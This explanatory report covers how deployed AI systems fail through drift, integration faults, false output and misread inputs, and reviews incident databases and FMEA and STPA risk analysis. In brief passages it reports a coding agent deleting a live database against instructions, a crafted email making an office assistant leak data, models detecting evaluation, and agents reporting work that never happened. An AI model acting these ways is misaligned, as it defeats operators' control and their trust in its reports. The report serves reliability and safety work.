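# Failures of AI systems after deployment: drift, integration faults, false output and misread inputs

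## What counts as a failure after deployment

An AI system fails after deployment when it departs from its intended operation while doing real work for users. Such systems include models that forecast sales, the cameras and software that steer a car, language models (which generate text), and agents (which use tools to take actions such as running commands or changing records). These systems have usually passed tests before release. They fail later because the world changes, the software around them breaks, they produce false statements, or they misinterpret input from a camera or a customer.

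Deployment includes partial release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates deployment from when a system enters "at least partial working operation". A chatbot that answers one customer in a hundred is therefore deployed. Accidents in laboratory training and testing, such as an agent wrecking a sealed test server, fall outside this report. The developer is the organisation that builds the model and the deployer is the one that puts it to use, though one company may be both.

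### Hazards, risk events and incidents

In 2024, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published definitions of AI incidents and AI hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI incident as an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to any of these harms.

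The OECD's definition of an AI incident is broad enough to include fraud committed with a cloned voice, even when the cloning software works perfectly. Narrower terms work better for failures. A risk event is an occurrence in which a deployed AI system departs from its intended operation and causes harm or could have caused it. An incident is a risk event that did cause harm or disrupted a service. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, such as an agent's unneeded permission to delete records.

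Definitions of an incident treat near misses differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, but notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public archive maintained by human editors, also includes them, but usually not when a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, which is near harm, whereas it usually isn't near harm if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

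Harm varies in type, severity, scale and reversibility, and the OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that some of it, such as money lost or people affected, is easier to count than the rest. Severity also matters legally, because the EU's AI Act requires reporting of "serious" incidents. The database's threshold is fairly low. According to Atherton and McGregor, a court filing that someone had to correct can qualify, but routine downtime can qualify only if it had consequences. An operator needs an even lower threshold, because an outage that stops customers from getting help disrupts the service whether or not the database would record it.

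### Where a fault can enter

A working AI system has at least six parts, and the model is only one of them. When people say "the AI got it wrong," the fault may be in one or more of these parts.

| Part | What it does | How a fault can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Turns an input into a forecast, label, text or action | Its training data no longer resemble the world, or never covered the case at hand |
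| Harness | Supplies the model with instructions, context, memory and tools | It drops part of a conversation, or passes on a failed lookup as an empty result |
| Serving stack | The hardware and software that run the model and return its output | A wrongly configured server cuts off or corrupts the output |
| Data feeds | Deliver prices, documents or sensor readings | They arrive late, in a new unit, or with a renamed field |
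| Tools | Look things up or change records | They return an error, or carry out a deletion that nobody intended |
| People | Configure the system, give it inputs, act on its output | They ask what the designers didn't foresee, or approve a wrong answer unread |

Atherton and McGregor count interfaces, tools, data, operators and workflows as parts of an "AI system". They consider AI implicated in a harm unless the same harm would probably have happened, in much the same way, without the system. AI can be implicated under this test even if the model was not at fault.

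### Four kinds of failure

An invented retailer of household goods can supply most of the examples.

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, while the model stays the same. For example, a retailer's model is trained to predict sales from price, week and weather. If a rival chain then closes and sales double under the same conditions, the model will forecast half the actual sales.

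An integration fault is a failure in the connection between the model and the software around it. For example, a supplier's feed switches from kilograms to grams, and the delivery-cost model produces a quote for a 1,200-gram kettle as if it weighed 1,200 kilograms.

A false output is an untrue or unsupported statement. For example, a retailer's chatbot might tell a customer that they have 90 days to return a toaster when the policy it received allows 30. When a language model produces a false output that sounds plausible, it is usually called a hallucination.

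A misread input is one that arrives intact but that the system mistakes for something else. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), for example, mentions stop-sign misidentification among the autonomous-vehicle entries.

To tell these failures apart, an engineer needs the saved input, the saved output and, eventually, the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome. The engineer first checks whether the input that reached the model matches what the source system held. If it doesn't, the fault is in the integration, and the model may have processed the bad input correctly. If it does, the engineer compares the input with the output. A photograph of a kettle labelled "lamp" is a misread input, while a stated return period that contradicts the policy document is a false output. Drift shows only across many cases,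 when errors grow or the mix of inputs shifts over days or months while the model version stays the same.

These categories overlap. For example, when a supplier redesigns its packaging, each photograph the system gets wrong is a misread input, and the rising share of such photographs is drift.

Drift also looks a lot like a regression, which is a loss of quality caused by a change that the developer or deployer made, such as a new model version, an edited instruction or a cheaper server setting. Drift comes from changes in the world outside the system. The operator can test for a regression by going back to the previous version. A regression normally disappears if the operator restores everything that changed, while drift remains because the older version fits the new conditions no better. Timing is weaker evidence. Regressions start on a release date and drift is often gradual, but drift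 can also be sudden, as when a competitor closes overnight. A developer can also cause a regression by updating a hosted model without the deployer noticing, so the deployer may believe that nothing changed.

Real incidents usually involve more than one kind of failure. Suppose the invented retailer lets customers send a photograph of a product and ask whether it is safe to use. A supplier releases a second version of a popular kettle, and over two months its share of all kettle photographs rises from zero to a third (drift). The image model labels the new kettle as the old one (misread input). The supplier then recalls the new kettle because of a faulty switch. The harness searches for recalls by product label and finds none because the label is wrong. It also searches by serial number, but that search times out and the harness gives the language model an empty list, as though the search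 had found no recalls (integration fault). The language model writes that the supplier has tested this kettle and that it is safe, which nothing in its context supports (false output). A customer keeps using the kettle and burns a hand.

The harness's treatment of timeouts was a hazard from the day it was written. Each reassurance sent to an owner of a recalled kettle was a risk event, and one became an incident when it led to a burn. Correct recognition of the kettle would have prevented the burn, and so would an accurate error message from the lookup. A more careful language model might not have. "I found no recall notices" accurately describes the empty list, and the customer might well have plugged the kettle in anyway. There is no good answer to which of the four "caused" the burn, but we can identify which repairs would have stopped it.

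### Why tests before release miss these failures

Tests before release miss some failures, most commonly because test conditions are limited. Rao and colleagues write that this evaluation mostly takes place in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. A test set also dates from before release, so it can't include cases that first arise afterwards. Rao and colleagues also point to some evidence that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use.

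A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one correct answer in a test doesn't establish that the next will be correct. Tests can also miss rare faults. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a test of 1,000 independent conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). At 50,000 conversations a day, the same fault would occur about five times daily. These figures assume that test conversations resemble live ones, which is optimistic.

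Finally, testing the model alone doesn't cover most of what the table above lists. Rao and colleagues point out that a live system has many components (cloud servers, processors, tools, filters) and users who interact with all of them. In the kettle case, the image model, the harness and the language model could each have passed a separate test, because the timeout mattered only when combined with a wrong label. Testing the whole system helps, but nobody can test every combination of software states and customers.

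### What incident collections can show

If tests miss failures, the obvious place to look is the record of what went wrong in use. Several organisations keep one.

The AI Incident Database collects public reports, mostly journalism, and its editors merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports 148 new entries between May and July 2026. Many incidents involve people misusing tools that worked, rather than malfunctions. In an analysis of 346 cases from 2025, described in Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety*, 179 involved synthetic voices, videos or images that impersonated someone.

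Incident reports often omit the cause of a malfunction. Paeth and colleagues write that reports of car accidents frequently lack the technical detail needed to tell one event from another, even where the causes could be as different as sudden braking on a highway and a misidentified stop sign. Sorting the database into the four kinds above would therefore involve much guesswork.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* collects and sorts its entries automatically. It draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated items. The OECD does not independently verify the stories, and an article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to create a second entry. The labels also warrant some caution. The roughly 19,500 entries include a plan to put a data centre into orbit,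 filed as a hazard. Another entry, filed as an incident, combines real attacks on Canadian government services with a model's breach of a simulated network in a test.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, September 2026) is a more careful source on agents. It catalogues 487 events disclosed since 2022, each with a source and a supporting quotation. It separates realised harm, where a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. An example of realised harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to alter anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. No customer is known to have lost anything,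 so the registry lists the case as demonstrated capability.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in live use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed by its finder or the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve realised harm, and it would be easy to quote that as the danger of running an agent. It is no such thing, as Kumar and colleagues insist. The percentage depends on how many vulnerability reports happen to sit in the catalogue next to the accidents. The 87 out of 92 is no better as a failure rate, because an agent's harmless blunder seldom gets written up. (Their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that they declare. It doesn't obviously push towards this kind of modesty.)

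The same difficulty affects every count drawn from news reports. The number of incidents in a collection is roughly the product of three quantities: how often people use AI systems, how often a use goes wrong, and what share of the failures is published and then reaches an editor. We can see the product but not the separate quantities. The database grew 55%, from 233 incidents to 362. If use had tripled while the failure rate per use halved and reporting stayed constant, the increase would have been 50%, so a rise of about this size could occur whether systems became much safer or more dangerous. Reporting has not stayed constant either, and TIME attributes part of the rise to greater media attention. On the OECD's monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this isn't a failure rate because it is measured against news articles rather than uses.

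Coverage is also uneven. Atherton and McGregor expect famous companies, spectacular events, wealthy countries and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. Drift and integration faults are probably the most underrepresented, because a retailer whose forecasts have been wrong for months, for example, has no reason to tell a newspaper.

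A collection of failures can establish that a given failure happens outside the laboratory, and how, which is enough to expose gaps in a test. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every case, an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent reads. InjecAgent therefore has no counterpart to the registry's 92 failures without an attacker, which include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish.

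## Listing possible failures and setting limits before release

Records of other organisations' failures are a good start for a list of what could go wrong. A deployer still has to work out how its own system could fail, and decide what to do about each failure before anyone is under pressure to keep the system running. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. State what the system is for and the conditions it will work under.
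2. List the ways it could fail.
3. Trace each failure to the harm it could cause.
4. Rate how severe and how frequent that harm would be.
5. Choose a control, meaning anything that prevents the failure or limits the harm.
6. Set a limit at which staff restrict the system or switch it off.
7. Name the person who makes that decision.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) follows a similar order, starting with the intended context and moving to risk analysis, then criteria, then measures. Setting the criteria before the measures makes it harder to pick a target the system already happens to meet.

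The invented retailer from earlier is about to release an assistant, built on a language model, that will answer questions about store policy and issue refunds. It will handle 10,000 customer conversations a day.

### Intended use and operating conditions

"Helps customers" is too vague to test. The team could instead specify that the retailer's assistant handles messages in English from customers in one country about orders from the past year, that it may refund up to $500, and that it passes any report of a dangerous product to a member of staff. A message in Polish then falls outside the operating conditions, and the team has to decide what should happen when one arrives.

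*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) puts poor specification of the "operational design domain", the conditions a system is designed to work in, first in its list of AI hazards. The paper classes this as a problem of the whole application, including its surroundings, so the AI developer can't fix it without people who know the business.

The statement also has to define failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, include unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so a refund of the right amount is a failure if the assistant issued it without authority. Abstention can count as a success if the system detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands over to a person. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents. An agent that lacks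 a permission it needs has failed if it carries on as though it had succeeded, but not if it reports the problem.

Pan and colleagues add that evidence of reliability is no longer valid once the model, its documents or its tools change. The retailer should therefore record which versions it analysed and retest whatever a later change affects.

### From faults to effects: FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team works out how each part of a system, or each step of a process, could go wrong and what would follow. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps. The team chooses a process, brings in people from different jobs and draws a flowchart. For each step in the flowchart, it lists the possible failures ("failure modes"), their causes and their effects. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability,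 usually from 1 to 10, where a high detectability score means that the failure is hard to notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and uses these numbers to decide what to fix first.

At the retailer, one step is "send the refund to the payment service". Suppose the service pays but its reply gets lost, and the harness sends the request again. The customer receives the money twice, and nobody notices until the accounts team checks the month's payments. The team might score this 3 for severity, 5 for probability and 7 for detectability, which multiply to 105. A sensible control would block a second refund for the same item.

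Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, applied the method to the Radiation Planning Assistant, a web tool from the MD Anderson Cancer Center that draws contours on a patient's scan and plans the radiotherapy. Experts had already analysed the tool twice, listing 68 failure modes for one cervical cancer treatment and later 290 for contouring and planning more widely. The team used four language models to look for failures missing from those lists. The models produced 190 candidates, and 79 remained after the team discarded 44 as meaningless or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates.

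The three failures with the highest scores all concerned responsibility. Users might skip a quality check because they assume the software or a colleague has done it, they might leave the check to others without saying so, or the clinic might never have told anyone to check the contours. Users at two South African centres found these risks credible, but said that their own division of duties made them less likely and that they had not met most of the top-ranked failures in practice. The study is good evidence that two careful expert lists had gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps mattered, since the average score of the 79 failures was only 36 out of 1,000.

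### From unsafe actions to causes: STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works in the opposite direction: the analyst starts with a harm, finds the actions that could lead to it, and then looks for causes. This suits software, where an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) sets out four steps, shown here with the retailer's assistant.

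1. List the people affected and what they could lose, then the hazards that could lead to each loss, and turn every hazard into a requirement. A customer could suffer a burn. The hazard is a report of a dangerous product that no member of staff sees. The requirement is that every such report reaches the product safety team the same day.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. The assistant decides which conversations go to the safety team, and the safety team decides on recalls.
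3. Take each action in the drawing and consider what would happen if it were missing, wrong, mistimed, out of order, too long or cut short. Here, the assistant might not pass on a report.
4. Work out why that could happen.

Suppose a customer tells an AI assistant that a kettle gave off sparks and asks for a refund. The assistant pays the correct amount and closes the conversation, because it has been told to settle returns without staff wherever it can. The safety team sees only the conversations that the assistant passes on, so an empty queue looks like a sign that no one has reported a hazard. The refund tool and the queue both worked correctly, so a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of either one would have no fault to start from. An FMEA of the whole complaints process might well include the missed handover.

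Hong and colleagues tried STPA on an everyday product, a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with a stake in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. A language model did much of the listing for under $2. Some hazards were obvious, such as incorrect output, but others were not, such as sending walkers into ecologically sensitive areas. Most usefully, putting their proposed monitoring dashboard through STPA's third and fourth steps showed them that nothing ensured anyone would look at it. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false alarms, and a person to check in with the operator every month.

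They also admit that the analysis quickly becomes unmanageable, and they worked out controls for only three of the 50 hazards. They didn't compare the list with failures in live use, so we can't tell what it missed.

Possible failures are easier to list for a narrower system. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied an adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting that conflicts with a user's clinic appointment, then emails the colleagues and reveals what the appointment is for, without any attacker or broken tool. The analysis produced two requirements, that the agent tell all attendees about a change and that it keep private details out of the message. Listing them together is useful because the duty to explain a change creates the opportunity for the leak. The team then turned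 the requirements into rules on which data may reach which tool, and checked them in a formal model. The checker found leaks without the rules and none with them, though it searched only sequences of limited length. The result is preliminary and concerns a model of an agent, and the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules.

Using a language model to help list possible failures introduces new ones. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that assist with safety analysis, and the hazards included unlogged model calls and a report emailed with unresolved validation errors.

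### Rating the failures

The retailer's team now has a long list. Three entries are enough to show the difficulty of ranking it. All the figures are invented.

| Failure | Share of conversations | Expected number | Cost of each | Expected cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about policy | 0.5% | 50 a day | $20 | $1,000 |
| Wrong refund | 0.02% | 2 a day | $300 | $600 |
| Missed report of a dangerous product | 0.001% | One in ten days | Possible injury | ? |

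To fill in the last cell, someone has to put a price on an injury. Suppose that one missed report in 100 ends in an injury and that the retailer pays $50,000 for each injury. Each missed report costs $500 on average, so at one every ten days the expected cost is $50 a day. Ranked by expected cost, the failure that could put a customer in hospital comes last, far below wrong information about returning toasters.

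The ranking depends on a price that the team chose and on two rates that it guessed. At $1 million per injury, missed reports would tie for first place at $1,000 a day. No affordable test before release is likely to confirm a rate of one in 100,000. (Estimating rare failures from samples of live conversations is discussed later.) The calculation also treats each missed report as a separate event, but a customer who reports a sparking kettle may be the first of many, and missing the report leaves other people using the same model.

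Severity therefore needs its own rating. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) bases severity on how many people a failure could affect, whether the harm is reversible, how independently the agent was acting, and whether someone could notice the problem before it causes harm. The paper's ratings are illustrative and nobody has validated them, but reversibility alone is enough to separate the retailer's cases. The retailer can correct a false answer or reclaim a refund, but it can't undo a burn. I expect most teams would agree on that without numbers. A reasonable rule is to deal first with every failure that could cause serious and irreversible harm, then rank the rest by expected cost.

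### The objection to multiplied scores

FMEA's risk priority number includes severity, but Shebl and colleagues argue that the number is mathematically unsound. It is the product of three scores, each of which is only a rank. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning. Only 120 different products are possible between 1 and 1,000, and the second highest is 900. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the product if the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 if they are 3 and 8.

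In the radiotherapy analysis, Nair and colleagues' experts scored "training content not fully understood" 9 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 1 for detectability. They scored the import of an outdated treatment plan 6, 2 and 6. Multiplying the three scores gives 72 for both failures, although the first is severe, common and easy to notice, while the second is less severe, rare and harder to notice. Both results are well below 125, the high-risk threshold that the team took from an earlier study.

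The result also depends heavily on who does the scoring. For the same 79 failures, the language models' scores averaged 110, while the experts' averaged 36. Part of this gap may come from the team keeping the higher-scoring version when it merged duplicates.

Defenders of the method can argue that the number only has to sort a long list, and that a rough order is better than none. The low rank of the training failure is also defensible if somebody does notice the misunderstanding before a patient is treated. Organisations that use the method do sometimes improve. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* summarises a study of needlestick injuries in dental clinics, in which risk priority numbers fell by at least 75% after the clinics made changes, and the injury rate also fell. This supports listing failures and acting on them, but it is little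 evidence for multiplying the scores, because the clinics might have made the same changes after reading the list in any order.

The objection seems right about thresholds. A team that ignores every failure below 125 is treating the product of the three scores as a measurement, which it isn't. The product does less harm as a sorting aid, provided that the team keeps the three scores visible and reviews every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. The retailer's dollar figures don't have this flaw, since rates and costs can be multiplied, but someone had to guess the figures.

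### Controls, limits and who decides

Hong and colleagues look for controls that prevent a hazard, make it less likely, make it less likely to cause a loss, or reduce the loss. When nobody knows how often a failure will happen, it helps to choose a control that works regardless of frequency. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) lists several such controls from older industries, including devices that shut a system down quickly, designs that fail safely, and compartments that stop damage from spreading.

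The retailer could send staff every message that mentions smoke, sparks, burns or shocks, regardless of how the assistant interprets it. Suppose this catches nine in ten of the reports that the assistant would otherwise miss, and gives staff 100 extra conversations a day to read. At three minutes each and $30 an hour, that costs $150 a day. With injuries priced at $50,000, it saves an expected $45 a day. A retailer that looked only at expected cost would reject the control, which is a good reason to consider other factors as well.

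The next step is to write down the limits.

| Failure | Limit | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about policy | 1% of a week's checked conversations | The assistant links to the policy page and stops explaining it | Head of customer service |
| Wrong refund | 7 in a day | Staff approve every refund | Duty manager |
| Missed report of a dangerous product | 1 | Staff take all conversations about faulty products | Head of product safety |

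A limit has to allow for chance variation. If wrong refunds average two a day and occur independently, there will be five or more on about one day in 19 even when nothing has changed. With a limit of five, the duty manager would soon start ignoring the false alarms. A limit of seven would cause a false alarm on only about one day in 220.

At the forecast rate, missed reports would reach their limit every ten days, and staff would have to take over these conversations each time. Rather than raise the limit, the retailer should hold the release until the assistant has the word filter, which would lengthen the interval to about 100 days. The limits should apply from the first day of a staged release, when only a small share of customers use the assistant.

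Naming the decision-maker matters because nobody was clearly responsible in any of the radiotherapy team's three highest-ranked failures or in the case of the unwatched dashboard, though these examples came from different methods and very different products. The person the retailer names needs a deputy for nights and weekends, and the authority to act without first persuading whoever gets credit for the assistant's savings. Some limits should take effect automatically. Pan and colleagues recommend turning an agent's operating rules into permissions and independent checks that the agent cannot waive.

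### When the list is incomplete

No list of possible failures is complete, and a list's length is a poor guide to how complete it is. Published analyses of radiosurgery contain from 86 to 409 failure modes, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*.

Shebl and colleagues checked two hospital teams' FMEAs of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin against three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, nine were of kinds that neither team had listed. Seven of those nine involved doses that patients never received, which was the most commonly reported failure. The study is small and isn't about AI, but it shows that teams can map the steps of treatment accurately and still overlook the possibility that a step won't happen. STPA's third step includes a check for missing actions, which might have helped.

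AI systems also develop new ways to fail after the list is finished. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a sepsis alert for premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators. They found that retraining, updates or wider use can outpace the existing safeguards, a kind of cause that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider. For example, if the retailer later lets its assistant advise on repairs, the old list won't cover the risk to a customer who opens a kettle on the assistant's advice.

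Incident reports can correct the list of possible failures if staff can easily match reports to it. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, gave staff at a German radiotherapy department a reporting screen with a button for each of 23 known failure modes and another for a new issue. Over 15 months, staff submitted 304 reports, of which 133 were relevant to the analysis. Ninety-one of these matched 11 failures already on the list. The other 42 led the team to add 16 new ones, including one in which a deep-learning model could mark normal tissue as a tumour. The new failures scored about as high as the old ones, so the original list's omissions were not all minor.

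The reports were much less useful for correcting the experts' frequency ratings. The team compared the number of reports of each failure with the number its rating implied, using a statistical test that runs continuously and signals when a rating is too low. The team never lowered a rating, because staff don't report everything. After 15 months, the evidence was strong enough to raise only one of the 23 ratings. Twelve of the original failures had produced no reports, which is not a good reason to delete them.

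## Connecting a model to business data and software

The wrong refunds on the retailer's list of failures may start outside the model. Most of the software in a working AI system fetches records, converts them, passes them to the model and acts on the result. Sculley, Holt and colleagues suggested in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest being "glue code".

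The idea that the software around a model deserves as much attention as the model comes largely from "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by D. Sculley and his colleagues at Google. Technical debt is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the extra work that moving quickly in software creates later. Sculley and his colleagues argued that machine learning adds further debt because a system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its code. Standard tools can list every piece of code that relies on another piece, but tools that did the same for data were far less common in 2015, so a team could change a field without knowing which models used it.

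### One refund, from record to action

A customer of the invented retailer writes to the assistant that she returned a dish brush last week and hasn't received her refund. Her request passes through at least six joins, or points where one part of the system hands something to another.

| Join | What can break | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer record to harness | A field is empty, or comes from last night's copy | The assistant tells her the brush hasn't arrived |
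| Record to fraud model | The live code prepares a value differently from the training code | An honest customer looks suspicious |
| Policy and messages to language model | The text is too long and the harness cuts off the end | The assistant misses an exception for damaged goods |
| Model output to refund program | The output has a wrong field name or extra text | The program crashes, or drops a detail |
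| Refund program to payment service | The reply is late and the program repeats the request | She gets two refunds |
| Harness to model provider | The provider has retired the model version | Every request fails, or a different version answers |

An input field that a model still uses can go missing long after people have stopped thinking about it. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company adopts new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its model's inputs, and the model still relies on them for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers.

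Mismatched processing is harder to spot because no field is missing. Suppose the retailer trained its fraud model on the number of days between delivery and return, but another team wrote the live code to count from the order date. Every customer then appears to have kept the goods several days longer than they did, so the model's scores shift.

### Why these faults are often silent

Ordinary software often crashes when it receives the wrong kind of data. A model is more likely to keep producing output, which makes the error harder to notice. The fraud model will turn any number of days into a score, and a language model will write a fluent reply using an outdated delivery status. Sculley and colleagues list plain numbers among their warning signs because a value such as 420 doesn't indicate what it measures or how a program should use it.

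Even correcting a data source can make a model's output wrong. Suppose a warehouse's scales have always read 10% heavy, and a delivery-cost model was trained on those readings. When someone repairs the scales, the model's quotes become too low, although every weight it receives is now accurate.

On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, caused both obvious and silent failures. Cloudflare uses a model to score whether each visit comes from a bot. The model depends on a file of input features, which a database query rebuilds every five minutes. A change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows, which increased the file from its usual 60 or so features to more than the software's limit of 200.

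Cloudflare (2025) reports in its postmortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, that its new traffic software crashed and visitors saw error pages. Its old software kept running without errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people. The crash was the worse failure for most users, but an automated test detected it within three minutes of the first errors.

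An agent's output can conceal a fault. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) describes cases in which the model's reply looked like a record of successful work, although the work had never been done and nothing alerted the harness or the user.

### Cents read as dollars

Suppose the retailer moves its orders to a new database. The old one stored the price of the dish brush as 4.20, in dollars, and the new one stores it as 420, in cents. Nobody updates the harness, which still treats the number as dollars. The assistant correctly decides that the customer is due a full refund, but the refund program sends her $420 instead of $4.20.

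A language model might flag $420 as too high a price for a dish brush, but the retailer shouldn't rely on that. The table compares five checks on the brush and on a $38.50 toaster.

| Check | Toaster: $3,850 refund | Brush: $420 refund |
|---|---|---|
| The amount is a positive number | Missed | Missed |
| The amount is no more than $500 | Caught | Missed |
| The amount is no more than the price in the order record | Missed | Missed |
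| The order record states its unit, and the unit is dollars | Caught | Caught |
| The amount matches the payment service's own record of the charge | Caught | Caught |

The $500 limit misses every item that cost $5 or less. Comparing the refund with the order record catches neither error, because the harness misreads both numbers in the same way. The payment service, however, has an independent record of what it charged the customer's card.

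The last check can also catch refunds that are too small. If a program read dollars as cents, the toaster's buyer would receive about 39 cents, which is below every maximum. For a full return, the refund should equal the charge minus any deduction the policy allows.

If the retailer issued 20 brush refunds a day, it would overpay by $8,316 a day. Its limit of seven wrong refunds a day wouldn't help, because nobody would count these refunds as wrong until the accounts team checked the month's payments.

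### Defects in real applications

Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed count of such faults in *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* They studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with retrieval, in which software searches a store of documents and adds relevant passages to the model's input. They confirmed 320 defects from users' reports, then searched all 100 applications for similar problems, bringing the total to 546 defects in 18 patterns. They counted a failure as an integration failure only if changing how the parts interact could reduce it, without retraining the model or repairing someone else's library.

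| Defect | Applications affected | Effects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input exceeds the model's length limit | 85% | Wrong answers, crashes | A chatbot tried to send the full text of a book |
| No check of input format | 83% | Wrong answers, crashes | A chatbot treated a scanned PDF as an empty file |
| Imprecise retrieval | 45% | Wrong answers, higher cost | A search on climate change returned cooking recipes |
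| Lost conversation history | 44% | Wrong answers | A chatbot forgot who wrote a document |
| Output in the wrong format | 26% | Wrong answers, crashes, poor display | A finance tool couldn't decode the model's text |
| Poor error handling | 10% | Crashes | A database tool gave users a vague error message |

Seventy-seven of the applications had more than three types of defect. Other patterns led to slow software or let one user reach another's data.

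These percentages are shares of applications with a defect, so they don't measure how often requests fail. A chatbot that mishandles long documents may work well on short ones. Some of the figures are probably out of date, because the code dates from May 2024 and one of the examples ran into a limit of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), far fewer than current models accept. Even with a better model, applications still need to check whether a PDF contains any readable text. The study also excludes closed commercial software.

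Shao and colleagues gave the database tool 1,534 requests in ordinary language, and 24% of the queries it generated had syntax errors. Simple rules, or another attempt with the error message included, could fix 26.9% of those errors. That would repair the queries for about 6% of all requests without changing the model.

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 popular open-source agentic AI projects and found many at the same connections. Mismatched data structures caused 28.0% of the faults, and changes in software that the projects depended on caused 21.9%. Wrong time values typically came from faulty date conversions, and weak error handling often hid the cause of a fault. Only 37 of the faults came from finished applications, while 234 came from frameworks, the toolkits that developers build on. The sample includes only problems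 that somebody noticed and developers resolved, so it probably undercounts silent faults.

### Valid format, wrong value

A language model has to write its answer in a fixed format before a refund program can use it. The format is usually JSON, a text format in which each value has a name, such as "order number". A schema lists the fields that must appear and the type of each value.

One formatting fault can hide another. In tests of nine model configurations, *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) found that the most common fault was markdown wrapping, where the model surrounds its JSON with formatting marks. The wrapped JSON often contained another violation, such as a value that was too long. An engineer who recorded only the wrapping would miss the second fault, and removing the marks often wouldn't fix the output.

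Constrained decoding prevents invalid structure by blocking, at each step, any next token that would break the schema. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested this on five small models. The share of valid output rose to 100% for all five, from between 78.6% and 92.9%. The method fixed errors such as a price written as text instead of as a number, but not answers in which the model had misunderstood the instructions.

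Larger models can also produce valid records that contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, produced valid records 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answers, and 46.9% of its records were entirely correct.

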